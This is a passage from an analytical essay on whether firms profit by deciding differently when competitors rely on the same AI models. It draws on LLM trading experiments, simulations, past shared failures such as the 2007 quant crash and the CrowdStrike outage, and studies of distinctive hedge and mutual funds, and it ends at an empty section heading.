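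This mistake greatly reduced the agents' payoffs. In another version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee told the agents when it was best to follow the crowd. When the price reacted slowly, these agents had an average expected payoff of 15 lire, the experiment's currency, compared with 3.8 for the original agents. All the agents received this advice, so we can't tell what one advised agent would have earned among unadvised ones. But the result does show that trading independently of the crowd can be less profitable than following it.

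The models differed more clearly when Hansen and Lee used red for the good signal and green for the bad one. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 behaved as before and Nova Pro mostly traded sensibly. In a market full of Claude 3.5 traders, a firm using Claude 3.7 or Nova Pro could have profited from the others' mistakes. Using a different AI model can therefore be enough to give a firm an advantage when the error is specific to one model. It helps much less against the shared bias that Ross and colleagues found across providers.

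Other experiments also find that sensible prices and similar behaviour can go together. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders mostly kept prices near their real value and seldom produced the booms and busts that human participants do. They also finished with more similar amounts of money than people did, even in markets that mixed different models. However, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that AI traders show many of the biases documented in human investors. It also finds that they act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do, so AI traders with similar expectations would probably make similar trades.

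Shared AI can also mislead people who try to learn from the crowd. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models analysts who recommend a stock one after another, some using their own evidence and others using the same AI signal. Repeated use of that signal makes a run of identical recommendations more likely. When firms share AI, ten rivals buying a stock is therefore weaker evidence than ten separate judgements, and a firm may have less reason to join them.

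The regulators' argument most lacks evidence about crises. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents' decisions become more dependent on one another when markets are under stress. If they do, experiments run in calm conditions understate both the damage to the market and the opportunity for a firm that decides independently.

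### Shared models or shared rules?

Kohli used the real returns of 20 large American stocks between 1990 and 2022 to simulate a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents are simple programs, not language models. Each agent forms a view of which stocks to favour, checks the client's risk every day and trades immediately. Half reduce their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve their holdings once a client has lost 15%. Kohli took the correlation between providers' views from Ross and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about how alike the models are.

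The agents' views were about as diverse as those of two independent investors, however many clients the agents served. Even perfect diversity among providers would have raised this number only to 3.5. Yet the similarity of views had little to do with market-wide selling. Kohli measured that selling by how far the agents caused the whole market to fall in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The next table shows how each change affected that fall when every agent adopted it and agents managed 5% of the market.

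| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide falls | Effect on clients' risk-adjusted return, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% | +0.03 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% | −0.02 |
| Capping the agents' trading on heavy days | −35% | 0.00 |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 |

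Changing providers did so little because an agent that dislikes one stock usually sells it to buy another. Shared views therefore moved money between stocks, while the risk rules made agents cut their total stock holdings. The feedback loop was also much weaker than in the example at the start of this section. Even in an extreme setting, where every agent followed the risk rules and agents managed 20% of the market, Kohli estimated *κ* at only 0.06. Most of the damage came from the first wave of selling.

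Whether a fund decides differently therefore depends more on its risk rule than on its AI vendor. A fund that switches to another vendor but keeps the usual risk rule will still sell when everyone else does. Without that rule, even a fund that uses the most popular model won't have to sell and can buy instead, but it gives up the protection the rule was meant to provide and will lose more money if the market keeps falling.

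The choice of provider did matter when one provider made a mistake. Kohli gave all the agents of a single provider a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% when it served 10%. An investor who avoided the mistake could therefore gain more when more rivals made it, as in the contests for a split prize. When Kohli misled every provider's agents at once, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3% whether or not one provider was dominant, and choosing a different provider would not have protected an investor.

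### Who takes the other side of a crowded trade?

Every sale needs a buyer, so each study includes some counterparty to the traders who act alike. In Ross and colleagues' market and in Hansen and Lee's experiment, a market maker sets prices by a formula. In Kohli's simulation, the other investors appear only as a rule for how far prices move when the agents trade. None of the three studies reports what a trader who acted differently from the rest would have earned. Kohli's estimates for clients come closest to this, but they assume that every agent changes at the same time. A lone fund that spread its sales over five days might do worse than its rivals, because it would still be selling after they had pushed the price down.

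Taking the other side can easily lose money. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, the market maker loses whatever a trader gains. It lost an average of 3.8 lire a trade to the original agents when the price reacted slowly, and 15 to those that followed the crowd when they should. The experiment exaggerates the losses, because the market maker assumed only a 14% chance that a trade came from somebody with real information, when the true chance was 95%. But a buyer in a real market faces the same danger, because a crowd may be selling for a good reason. If buying from a mistaken crowd gains 4% and buying from a well-informed one loses 8%, the buyer breaks even only if the crowd is mistaken two-thirds of the time.

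Kohli's simulation gives a rough idea of how much a buyer could gain when rules alone cause the selling. With agents managing 5% of the market, the worst 1% of five-day periods had falls of at least 1.4% in one set of runs and about 2% in another. The effect of the selling fades by a fixed fraction each day, so if the agents stopped trading and volatility stayed the same, half of the fall would reverse in about 27 trading days. A buyer at the very bottom would gain 0.7–1% over that time, but the index would typically move about 6% up or down for unrelated reasons. The buyer would therefore need many such episodes to show that the profits weren't luck.

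A firm that decides differently could gain more in a fast crash. Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with AI agents managing 10% of the market, and at the worst point the agents' trading left prices about 9% lower than they would have been without it. Someone who bought then could have gained about 10% if the whole gap had closed, but they would have been buying during a crash in which the same stocks lost 40% even without the agents. In a replay of the slower 2008 decline, the agents sold early and bought back before the end, and the market's lowest point was slightly higher than without them.

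The opportunities were also larger in individual stocks. In one set of runs, the agents moved single stocks by 3.9% or more in the most extreme 1% of cases, compared with about 2% for the whole market. Shared views matter most in individual stocks, and an investor with independent information about companies would have the best chance there. However, Kohli assumes that the agents' views contain no information about the stocks. If real models are often right about stocks, part of these price movements would be permanent, and betting against the movements would be less profitable.

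All of these estimates leave out competition from other dissenters. If several funds keep cash ready to buy whenever AI agents sell, they will stop the price from falling as far, which is good for stability but leaves less profit for each fund. A firm could also profit by predicting the agents' rules, selling just before they do, and buying back at the bottom. Its early selling would make the fall worse. Kohli acknowledges that investors who anticipate the agents could make these falls smaller or larger, but doesn't model such investors.

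## Who gained when widely shared methods failed in the past?

The simulations above leave out the investors who buy when AI agents sell, so we can't use them to estimate what those investors would earn. Past failures give some idea. Several times, many competitors have relied on the same trading method, kind of loan or software, and it has failed for all of them at once. Firms that hadn't relied on it usually lost less than their rivals, but fewer of them made money from the failure. Most of those that did had spare cash or spare capacity.

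### The quant crash of August 2007

Quantitative market-neutral funds use computer models to choose hundreds of stocks to buy and hundreds to bet against. They bet against a stock by selling borrowed shares, which they hope to buy back for less. The total amounts bet for and against stocks are equal, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly affect the fund. But in the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses, even though the stock market rose on the first three days.

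Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) used a simple trading rule as a stand-in for their strategies. Each day, the rule buys the previous day's worst-performing stocks and bets against the best. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.15% in 2006, as more funds competed for the same profits. Funds made up for the decline by borrowing. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund following the rule needed positions worth about eight times its own money, making its gains and losses four times those of a fund that didn't borrow.

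Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds suddenly sold their portfolios, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgages. This pushed down the stocks that similar funds owned and pushed up the ones they had bet against. Those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. On Friday the process reversed.

| August 2007 | The simple rule | With borrowing | What is left of 100 | S&P 500 |
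|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | 95.4 | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | 84.6 | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | 74.9 | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | 92.6 | +0.04% |

A fund that borrowed and kept its positions through the four days lost about 7%, while a fund that used the same model but sold everything on Thursday evening lost 25%.

Khandani and Lo stress that their explanation is tentative and rests on indirect evidence. If it is right, the models weren't necessarily wrong about the stocks. They imagine many funds that buy every stock with an odd identification number and bet against every stock with an even one. If one fund closed its positions quickly, the others would lose money, whether or not the method was sensible. On this explanation, the damage came from similar positions and borrowed money, much as the damage in Kohli's simulation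 came mainly from risk rules.

### Who profited from the crash?

Most investors who didn't use these methods were unaffected. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) reports that the crash did little harm to the market index, and therefore to people who just owned shares. To profit, an investor had to buy what the funds were selling. Khandani and Lo (2008) estimated what someone would have earned by doing this without borrowing.

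| Positions taken on | Return after one day | Return after five days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | −1.47% | +3.44% |
| Tuesday 7 | −2.88% | +4.52% |
| Wednesday 8 | −3.99% | +8.20% |
| Thursday 9 | +6.85% | +8.96% |
| Friday 10 | −1.46% | −1.49% |

Five-day returns of 8% or 9% are very large, but they were available only to those who bought on one of two days, and a buyer who was a day late lost money. There were probably few buyers on those two days. Khandani and Lo suspect that fast-trading funds, which normally buy from anyone in a hurry to sell, withdrew on the Wednesday after losing money on Monday and Tuesday.

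The hypothetical buyer in this table follows the same kind of rule as the funds that were losing money. The buyer needed only money that no lender could call back that week, not a different opinion about the stocks.

Some investors who bought after the losses of August 2007 also gained. On 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) announced that it and several outside investors, including Eli Broad, were putting $3 billion into Global Equity Opportunities, one of its quantitative funds, which was then worth about $3.6 billion. Goldman blamed the losses partly on overlapping trades and argued that prices had fallen further than the fundamentals justified. *Troubled Goldman fund on upswing* (InvestmentNews, 2007) reports that the fund gained 12% that week, after losing 30% earlier in the month. If the new money was invested for the whole week, it earned about $360 million. An investor who held the fund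 through both the loss and the gain still had only about 78% of their money.

Institutional Investor's *Dog Days of Alpha* reported that Broad called the investment an easy decision because the new investors thought the fund's long-term strategy was sound. An existing investor was leaving after months of poor returns. The fund also used its stronger position to reduce risk by borrowing less, which lowered its leverage from about 6 times to 3.5.

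Hedge funds that used other methods didn't gain as a group. Khandani and Lo report that all ten main categories in one hedge-fund index lost money in August 2007, including funds that specialise in betting on falling prices. Market-neutral funds lost the least, at 0.39%, perhaps because the index left out some of the worst-hit ones. Problems with mortgages and credit were hurting other funds that month, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the crash. But they don't suggest that using a different method was enough to profit from it.

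### The AI sell-off of October 2026

In October 2026, hedge funds lost heavily after crowding into shares in AI-related companies, such as chipmakers and data-centre operators. There is no evidence that AI models led them to buy these shares, but the case is relevant because human stock pickers and computer-driven funds made the same bet. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs data on stock pickers, computer-driven funds and funds that combine several strategies. There was no day between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2025 on which all three groups lost more than 0.8%, but there were three such days in 2026 by mid-October.

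An investor who just held the S&P 500 would have lost less that month than the average hedge fund. The index fell 0.87%, while hedge funds lost 1.25% and market-neutral funds lost 2.48%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. But some large funds made money. The next table uses returns from Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*. The last column shows each fund's return before October, calculated from those figures.

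| Fund | October 2026 | January to October | January to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantedge | +7.2% | +60% | +49% |
| Citadel Wellington | +1.7% | +15.3% | +13.4% |
| D. E. Shaw Composite | +0.7% | +16.0% | +15.2% |
| Millennium | −2.3% | +5.7% | +8.2% |
| ExodusPoint | −2.4% | +1.6% | +4.1% |
| Balyasny | −3.4% | −2.7% | +0.7% |

At the end of October, Citadel was 9.6 percentage points ahead of Millennium for the year, but it had already been 5.2 points ahead when the month began. The other two winners had also started the month well ahead of the losers. The winners may therefore have been better funds in general, and not just different in October. Hedgeweek doesn't report what they held, so they may also have taken less risk or been lucky.

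It was also risky then to buy what most others were selling. After a short rally in early November, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% in a day.

### Which banks gained in 2008?

The 2008 crisis more closely resembles a shared AI model making a mistake, because many banks made the same misjudgement. They lent against American homes, or bought securities backed by such loans, assuming that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once. When prices fell, stronger banks bought weaker ones. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual's banking business, Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, and Bank of America bought Countrywide and Merrill Lynch. The market share these banks gained has lasted for many years, unlike the profits of August 2007.

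Longer history suggests that the firms that gained were not rewarded for better judgement. No BS Bitcoin's *Survival of the Biggest* quotes a summary of research on more than 11,000 banks in 17 advanced economies since 1870. A country's five largest banks typically gained market share in a crisis, because smaller banks failed more often or merged into others. Yet the largest banks had tended to take more risk beforehand, and their shareholders lost more, which we would not expect if good judgement explained the gains.

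A fair test of judgement would compare banks of similar size and capital, only some of which had avoided the bad loans. The bank purchases of 2008 don't allow that comparison, because the buyers were already among the largest banks in the country. Some buyers also had government support, as JPMorgan did when it bought Bear Stearns. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (2014) notes that banks can buy a distressed rival's assets at fire-sale prices, possibly with such support.

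Firms that gained market share also didn't always make a profit. Bank of America bought Countrywide, which had been the largest home lender in the United States, and Countrywide's old mortgages cost it tens of billions of dollars. Even cautious banks found it harder to borrow, because lenders couldn't easily tell which banks were sound.

### The last bank standing

In Perotti and Suarez's *Last Bank Standing* (2001), a bank can have good reason to be cautious even when its rivals are not, because a surviving bank can take over the business of those that fail.

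For example, suppose two banks each have future business worth 20. Speculative lending earns a bank an extra 3 now, but there is a 10% chance of a slump that destroys any bank that has done it. If only one bank survives, it takes over the other's customers, and its business is then worth 50.

| What a bank can expect | If its rival is cautious | If its rival speculates |
|---|---|---|
| If it is cautious | 20 | 23 |
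| If it speculates | 21 | 21 |

Each bank does best by doing the opposite of its rival, which is another case of negative frequency-dependent selection. A bank gains from caution only because the other is reckless, and only if it can take over the failed bank. If a new bank quickly replaced the failed one, the survivor's business would still be worth only 20, and both banks would speculate. Bailing out the reckless bank would also remove the survivor's gain. Perotti and Suarez therefore recommend that governments let solvent banks take over failed ones, even though this temporarily reduces competition.

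In this example the cautious bank is ahead by 2 on average, but 90% of the time there is no slump and it ends up 3 behind, so its owners need patience. The argument also applies only when a shared mistake is bad enough to destroy rivals. Ten lenders that overlook the same self-employed borrowers earn a little less than they could, but they stay in business and keep their customers.

### Does holding different assets make it cheaper to sell?

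Investors can also benefit from holding different portfolios from others when they have to sell. In Wagner's *Systemic liquidation risk and the diversity-diversification trade-off*, selling costs more when other investors have to sell at the same time, as in the crisis of 2008–09. Investors therefore choose different portfolios, even though this spreads their own risks less widely.

An example with two investors and two assets, A and B, illustrates the trade-off. Each asset has an 8% chance of losing 20% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 40%, independently of the other. An investor who loses 20% or more overall has to sell everything.

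| Portfolios | Chance that the first investor has to sell | Chance that both have to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold half A and half B | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| The first holds only A, the second holds half of each | 10% | 2.8% |
| The first holds only A, the second only B | 10% | 1% |

Two investors who both diversify have to sell less than half as often as two who specialise in different assets, but they always sell at the same time. If selling together costs more than 2.5 times as much as selling alone, both have lower selling costs when they hold different assets. If only one specialises, that investor saves money only if selling together costs more than four times as much as selling alone. *Systemic Portfolio Diversification* finds a similar trade-off in a model with two banks. Diversifying less makes a sale more likely, but makes a costly sell-off by both banks less likely.

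A fund whose AI model picked different shares from everyone else's would get this benefit even if its picks were no better. But the benefit wouldn't make the fund richer than its rivals on average. In an earlier summary of the work, Wagner (2008) reports that once investors have settled on their portfolios, they all do equally well after the costs of selling, however diversified they are, much like the ten firms in the earlier contest. Popular assets also become cheaper, to make up for the risk of having to sell them when many others are selling, so an investor who avoids them has to pay more for other assets.

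### Airlines and the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines use such computers to check in passengers and track crews. Fortune (2024) reported that some American airlines, including Southwest and Alaska, didn't use CrowdStrike and had relatively few cancellations. The table combines Woodard's first-day figures with weekend estimates from the research firm Bernstein, reported in *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* (Rogelberg, 2024).

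| Airline | Hit by the faulty update | Flights cancelled on the first day | Share of flights cancelled that weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Yes | about 1,200 | about 30% |
| United | Yes | 649 | about 12% |
| American | Yes | 408 | about 5% |
| Southwest | No | 234 | – |

At least on the first day, the airlines that shared the faulty software differed more from one another than American did from Southwest. PhocusWire's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that American had largely recovered by that evening and cancelled only 51 of its main flights the next day. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, which its chief executive said cost $500 million. Bernstein's analysts mainly blamed Delta's dependence on its Atlanta hub, where stranded passengers piled up, along with its larger planes and more varied fleet. CrowdStrike and Microsoft claimed that Delta's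 competitors relied on their technology even more, though both companies were in a dispute with Delta and had an interest in saying so. A firm that uses the same software as its rivals can therefore gain much of the advantage of independence just by recovering faster.

At least one airline made money from the outage. JetBlue, which had few problems, raised its revenue forecast in September, partly because it had carried passengers whose flights other airlines had cancelled. It didn't say how much this was worth, and an analyst at Citi thought some of the improvement might be temporary. Airlines could take these passengers only if they had empty seats in the middle of the summer holidays. In September it was still unclear whether Delta's customers would come back, but a few days of disruption didn't change Delta's strengths, such as its Atlanta hub, which one of the Bernstein analysts said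 any airline would badly want.

Southwest and Alaska did not need better judgment than CrowdStrike's to escape its outage. The outage is therefore good evidence about what happens when an AI provider's service goes down, but poor evidence about what happens when its model makes a wrong prediction about a borrower or a job applicant.

### Would firms outside a shared AI model gain in the same way?

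Firms that avoid a failing method can still depend on firms that use it. The quantitative funds that suffered in August 2007 were outside the mortgage business and held ordinary shares that were easy to sell. If Khandani and Lo are right, the funds suffered because investors with losses elsewhere sold what they could. Nine years earlier, the simple trading rule had shown no sign of stress when Russia defaulted and funds that traded bonds collapsed. Stocks and bonds seem to have become more closely connected since then because more funds and banks held both.

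This would probably be a bigger problem with AI, because the same few models serve many industries. A firm that decides differently from its direct competitors can still be hurt by the mistakes of its suppliers, customers and bank. A lender that employs its own loan officers still loses money if its borrowers' employers all make the same bad investment on one model's advice. A manufacturer that makes its own forecasts still has to close its factory if a supplier's AI system orders the wrong parts.

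Unlike the earlier failures, many AI mistakes would also create no sudden chance for the outsider to profit. Share prices rebounded within days in 2007, failed banks came up for sale in 2008, and Delta's passengers needed another flight that week. If employers all reject the same good applicants, a firm that hires them may gain steadily rather than all at once, so it has less need for a large cash reserve. The hiring and lending models are a better guide to those gains than a financial crisis is.

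These cases give little support to the idea that the gains would go to firms that rely on human judgement. The best-documented buyers of 2007 invested in a computer-driven fund, the banks that gained in 2008 had size and capital, and the unaffected airlines used other software. Human stock pickers were part of the crowd in October 2026.

Finally, these cases are famous because a shared method failed. They leave out the years when it worked, so they overstate how often firms gain by deciding differently. Goldman's fund, for example, had returned 13.6% a year between May 2003 and June 2007. At that rate, $100 invested at the start would have grown to about $169, and a 30% loss would then have left about $118. An investor who had stayed out to avoid the crash could easily have ended up with less.

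Lists of shared failures also leave out firms whose unusual methods failed while their rivals' worked. After a severe winter storm in December 2022, Southwest's outdated software couldn't restore its schedule, and the airline cancelled almost 17,000 flights. That was more than twice as many as Delta cancelled after the CrowdStrike outage in 2024, but it isn't on those lists because only Southwest had the breakdown.

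## How much do distinctive firms earn in ordinary times?

Researchers can follow thousands of investment funds through good years and bad, including funds that later closed, and compare the funds that behave like their peers with those that don't. This way, they avoid picking out famous failures.

Sun, Wang and Zheng (2012), in *The Road Less Traveled*, did this for hedge funds. They measured how unusual each fund was with a Strategy Distinctiveness Index, which is

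1 − (correlation between the fund's returns and the average returns of funds with the same style)

over the previous 24 months. A fund that rises and falls exactly in step with its peers scores 0, and one whose returns are unrelated to theirs scores 1. In the following year, the most distinctive fifth of funds beat the least distinctive fifth by 3.5% after adjusting for risk.

This is probably the best single estimate of what distinctive firms earn, but it isn't a pure diversity premium. The index describes a fund's results, not how it makes decisions, so a manager who picks stocks at random could also score high. The 3.5% also includes any difference in average accuracy between the two groups.

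### Why do two studies of hedge funds disagree?

In *Should hedge funds deviate from the benchmark?*, Panopoulou and Voukelatos reached nearly the opposite conclusion from data on 9,533 hedge funds between 1994 and 2015. They measured how far a fund's return in a single month was from the average for its style, then divided this by the average distance for all funds of that style. A typical fund therefore scores about 1, whether its return is above or below the average.

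The two measures can give completely different results. In this example, one fund copies its group but borrows enough to triple its gains and losses, while the other follows an unrelated strategy.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Average distance from group | Strategy Distinctiveness Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | +2% | −2% | +2% | −2% | – | – |
| Copies the group with borrowed money | +6% | −6% | +6% | −6% | 4 points | 0 |
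| Does something unrelated | +1% | +1% | −1% | −1% | 2 points | 1 |

The copycat is twice as distinctive as the independent fund when measured by distance, but not distinctive at all when measured by correlation. Panopoulou and Voukelatos found that the two measures were negatively related in their data, and that a fund's volatility was by far the strongest predictor of its distance score. A single month's distance score is also partly luck. The gap in scores between the top and bottom fifths of funds shrank by about two-thirds in one month.

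Even by this measure, distinctive funds earned more before accounting for all of their risk. The most distant fifth returned 1.19% a month and the least distant fifth 0.75%. Adjusting for common market risks reduced the lead to 0.20 percentage points a month, or about 2.4 a year. But the distant funds' returns varied much more for reasons specific to each fund, and relative to that variation they did only about half as well as the least distant funds.

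When Panopoulou and Voukelatos also compared funds with similar volatility, fees, age and other characteristics, the relationship reversed. Each extra point of distance went with a monthly return 0.06 points lower after adjusting for market risks. This implies a difference of about 1.8% a year between the most and least distant fifths of funds. However, the risk-adjusted returns came from 24 months of data, so the comparison may partly reflect how funds performed before they became distant.

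The correlation measure is more relevant here, because a firm that decides by other means should succeed and fail at different times from its rivals. Still, the finding about risk should concern any firm that has to survive until its unusual choices succeed. The funds may also have differed between the studies, which used different databases, periods and performance calculations.

Funds that are distinctive by the correlation measure don't always earn more either. *When it pays to follow the crowd* (Bollen, Hutchinson and O'Brien, 2021) applied the measure to commodity trading advisors, which are funds that trade futures contracts. The least distinctive fifth of these funds earned 5% a year more than the most distinctive fifth. In a simulation that picked five funds at random from each group every year, the conformist funds returned an average of 6.30% a year and the distinctive funds 0.66%.

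The conformists mostly followed momentum, which means buying what has recently risen and betting against what has recently fallen. If a standard momentum strategy gained 10%, a typical conformist gained 6.7% from it and a typical distinctive fund gained nothing. The distinctive funds did better when momentum lost money. But momentum was profitable often enough in these years to be the best available method, so funds that avoided the crowd were much less accurate, and their rarity didn't make up for that.

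### How much of the gain do managers keep?

A fund's investors receive its returns, while the company that runs the fund earns fees. A distinctive fund could therefore do well for its investors without its managers gaining much. *Mutual Funds Apart From the Crowd* (Vozlyublennaia and Wu, 2016), a working paper hosted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, measures how both groups fared. It covers 3,538 American stock funds from 1991 to 2014.

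One study used three years of returns to group similar funds into a tree. The algorithm first joins the funds that are most alike, then joins those clusters to others. A fund that joins late resembles few others and counts as unique. Funds at the 75th percentile of uniqueness earned 0.41 to 0.59 percentage points more per year after fees than otherwise similar funds at the 25th percentile. Their expenses were also 0.107 percentage points higher, of which 0.092 went to the managers.

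Managers therefore took 86% of the increase in expenses, but only 13–18% of the whole gain. For a fund of $1 billion, the gain before expenses is about $5.2–7.0 million a year. Investors kept $4.1–5.9 million of this, managers got $920,000, and other service providers got $150,000. The average management fee was 0.70% of assets, so an extra 0.092 points still increases managers' revenue per dollar by 13%. However, unique funds tended to be smaller, so their managers' total revenue may not have been higher.

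Managers of unique funds also benefited because investors responded about 22% less to their past performance. The difference was greater after poor performance, and Vozlyublennaia and Wu suggest this was because dissatisfied investors had no close substitute. Unique funds that did badly also tended to keep doing badly. A distinctive firm can therefore keep customers without making better decisions, although some unusual strategies drive investors away.

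The gain for mutual funds is much smaller than Sun and colleagues' 3.5%, partly because moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile is a smaller change than moving from the bottom fifth to the top fifth. Mutual funds are also much more alike than hedge funds. Their median Strategy Distinctiveness Index was 0.05, so a typical fund's returns had a correlation of 0.95 with its group's. In Panopoulou and Voukelatos's hedge fund data, the median was 0.53.

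### Moderate difference among banks

There is less evidence outside investment. *To be different, or to be the same?* (Deephouse, 1999) found that banks moderately different from their competitors did best. Deephouse argues that a firm faces less competition if it is different, but that customers and others are more likely to see it as legitimate if it resembles its rivals. At some point, the further loss of legitimacy outweighs the benefit of even less competition.

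How different a firm should be from its competitors probably depends on the market. A later study of small firms, *To be different or to be the same*, found that resembling similar-sized firms helped only when they served the same markets. Resembling the industry leader could also help, but serving the same markets as the leader could cancel the benefit.

Deephouse's result is only loosely related to AI, because banks can have different strategies and still make the same mistakes. If one bank lends mainly to farmers and another to homeowners, they compete less, even if both use the same model to choose borrowers. Conversely, two banks with the same mix of loans could choose their borrowers in different ways.

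### Did funds that adopted AI earn more?

The most direct evidence on generative AI comes from *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Hedge funds rarely disclose how they use AI, so Sheng and colleagues inferred it from the funds' trades. They had ChatGPT read companies' earnings calls and predict changes in things like revenue and employment. Then they measured how much more of the variation in a fund's trades they could explain by adding these predictions to ordinary financial data. If the ordinary data explained 20% and adding the predictions raised this to 46%, the fund's reliance on AI was 26 percentage points, which was about the average.

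By this method, 21% of hedge fund companies were using generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. A survey of 33 of the companies broadly supported the measure. After ChatGPT's release, companies at the 75th percentile of reliance on generative AI earned risk-adjusted returns 2–4% a year higher than those at the 25th. There was no such gap before. Sheng and colleagues calculated these returns from the stocks that the companies reported holding each quarter, so the figures leave out fees and bets against stocks.

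In these data, the hedge funds that relied least on AI earned lower returns, on average, than heavier users between mid-2022 and September 2024, while adoption was still spreading. But when only a fifth of hedge funds used generative AI, the adopters were the ones deciding differently. Part of their gain may have come from seeing things that few rivals had seen yet, and part from analysing companies better. We can't tell from the returns alone how much came from each.

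The gains went to larger, older and more active hedge funds, while mutual funds and other asset managers saw no clear benefit. Hedge funds that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release gained about five times as much from the same increase in reliance as those that hadn't. All of these funds could use ChatGPT, so the successful ones probably owed their advantage to what they combined it with.

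An older generation of AI funds also did well while there were few of them. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) studied hedge funds that described using AI to predict prices and choose trades. According to NBER's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), these funds beat others by about 0.5% a month before 2017 and by roughly nothing afterwards. Even in 2023, they made up only 2.7% of the hedge funds studied, so the early success of AI is another case of a rare method doing well.

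### Do AI funds resemble one another?

If shared AI gives an advantage to firms that decide differently, the funds that use it should trade increasingly alike, and those that trade most alike should earn less. Studies conflict on whether these funds are trading more alike, and there is almost no evidence on whether the most similar ones earn less.

In the current version of their paper, Chen and colleagues find that AI funds move together less than other hedge funds. The average correlation between two AI funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for two funds that didn't use AI. But an August 2025 draft, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, reported that AI funds moved together more. Because the finding reversed between drafts, it is weak evidence either way. Many of these funds also date from before ChatGPT and may well have built their own systems,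 so they can't show what happens when funds rent the same model.

Investors' holdings have become slightly more alike. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) compares American institutions' reported portfolios using a measure that is 0 if two portfolios have no stocks in common and 1 if they hold the same stocks in the same proportions. The average rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2017–2022. The overlap in institutions' ten largest holdings grew more, from 38% to 52%. However, these figures compare two periods, not users and non-users of AI. A few technology companies also grew enormously in those years, which would have made many portfolios more alike even if investors made decisions the same way as before.

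*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) uses simulated portfolios to compare institutions that adopt AI with those that don't. Similarity rose by 58% among the adopters and by 19% among the rest, but because the portfolios are simulated, these figures illustrate the paper's theory and aren't evidence for it. None of these studies tests whether the AI users that most resemble one another earn lower returns.

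### Does being different cause the higher returns?

Sun and colleagues tested whether skilled managers are more likely to pursue unusual strategies. If they are, distinctive funds could earn more even if being different doesn't itself raise returns.

Suppose skilled managers earn 7 percentage points a year more than unskilled ones, whatever strategy they use. If three-quarters of distinctive funds have a skilled manager, compared with a quarter of conformists, the distinctive funds will earn 3.5 points more on average. An unskilled manager who switched to an unusual strategy would gain nothing. If skill were worth only 4 points, it would explain 2 points of the 3.5-point gap, and being different could account for at most the other 1.5.

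Weak managers also have reasons to be different. Hedge fund managers usually share in large gains but not in losses, so an unskilled one may gamble on something unusual. Panopoulou and Voukelatos cite research by Jin and colleagues in which both the worst and the best past performers moved towards distinctive strategies, the worst apparently to recover their losses and the best from overconfidence. This selection could make being different look less profitable than it is.

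Skill may not be fully separable from being different. A manager who correctly sees that a stock is cheap earns little if everybody else has already bought it. In a market like this, skill pays mainly when it leads to a different decision. Firms need to know whether they would gain by deciding differently with the skill they already have.

Some studies come closer to answering this by comparing results within one company or one manager. Chen and colleagues found that AI funds earned about 0.35% a month more than other funds run by the same company. This rules out differences between companies as the explanation, but a company may give its AI fund the best staff.

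In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) used machine learning to predict whether mutual fund managers would buy or sell, and got 71% of the trades right. They found that the least predictable managers did much better than their peers. Within a single manager's portfolio, the stocks whose trades were hardest to predict also did better than the rest. General skill can't explain that second result, because the manager is the same, but knowledge of particular stocks could, since managers may act unpredictably on the stocks they know most about. The predictions are also based on past behaviour, so a trade can be hard to predict even when many rivals are making it too.

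The cleanest test would leave a firm alone and change its rivals. If more of its rivals moved to a shared model while the firm kept the same staff and methods, any rise in its earnings relative to theirs would have to come from the change in the rivals. The shared model would also need to be exactly as accurate as the methods it replaced, since otherwise the firm might gain only because its rivals had become worse. An AI vendor could run this test by giving all its clients the same model in some markets and giving them several equally accurate models that make different mistakes in others. Researchers would then compare how well firms outside the experiment did in the two kinds of market.

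An earlier summary of *Generative AI and Asset Management* describes using ChatGPT outages to check whether the tool itself improved its users' returns. Outages are less suitable for measuring a diversity premium, because they make rivals' decisions less alike, which should hurt a firm that doesn't use ChatGPT, but probably also less accurate, which should help it.

Any such test would need to be large. Suppose a fund's annual return typically varies by 10 percentage points for reasons specific to that fund. To detect a premium of 1% a year with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 1,600 funds in each group for one year, or 160 for ten years, even if these variations were completely independent of one another.

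### A reasonable range for the premium

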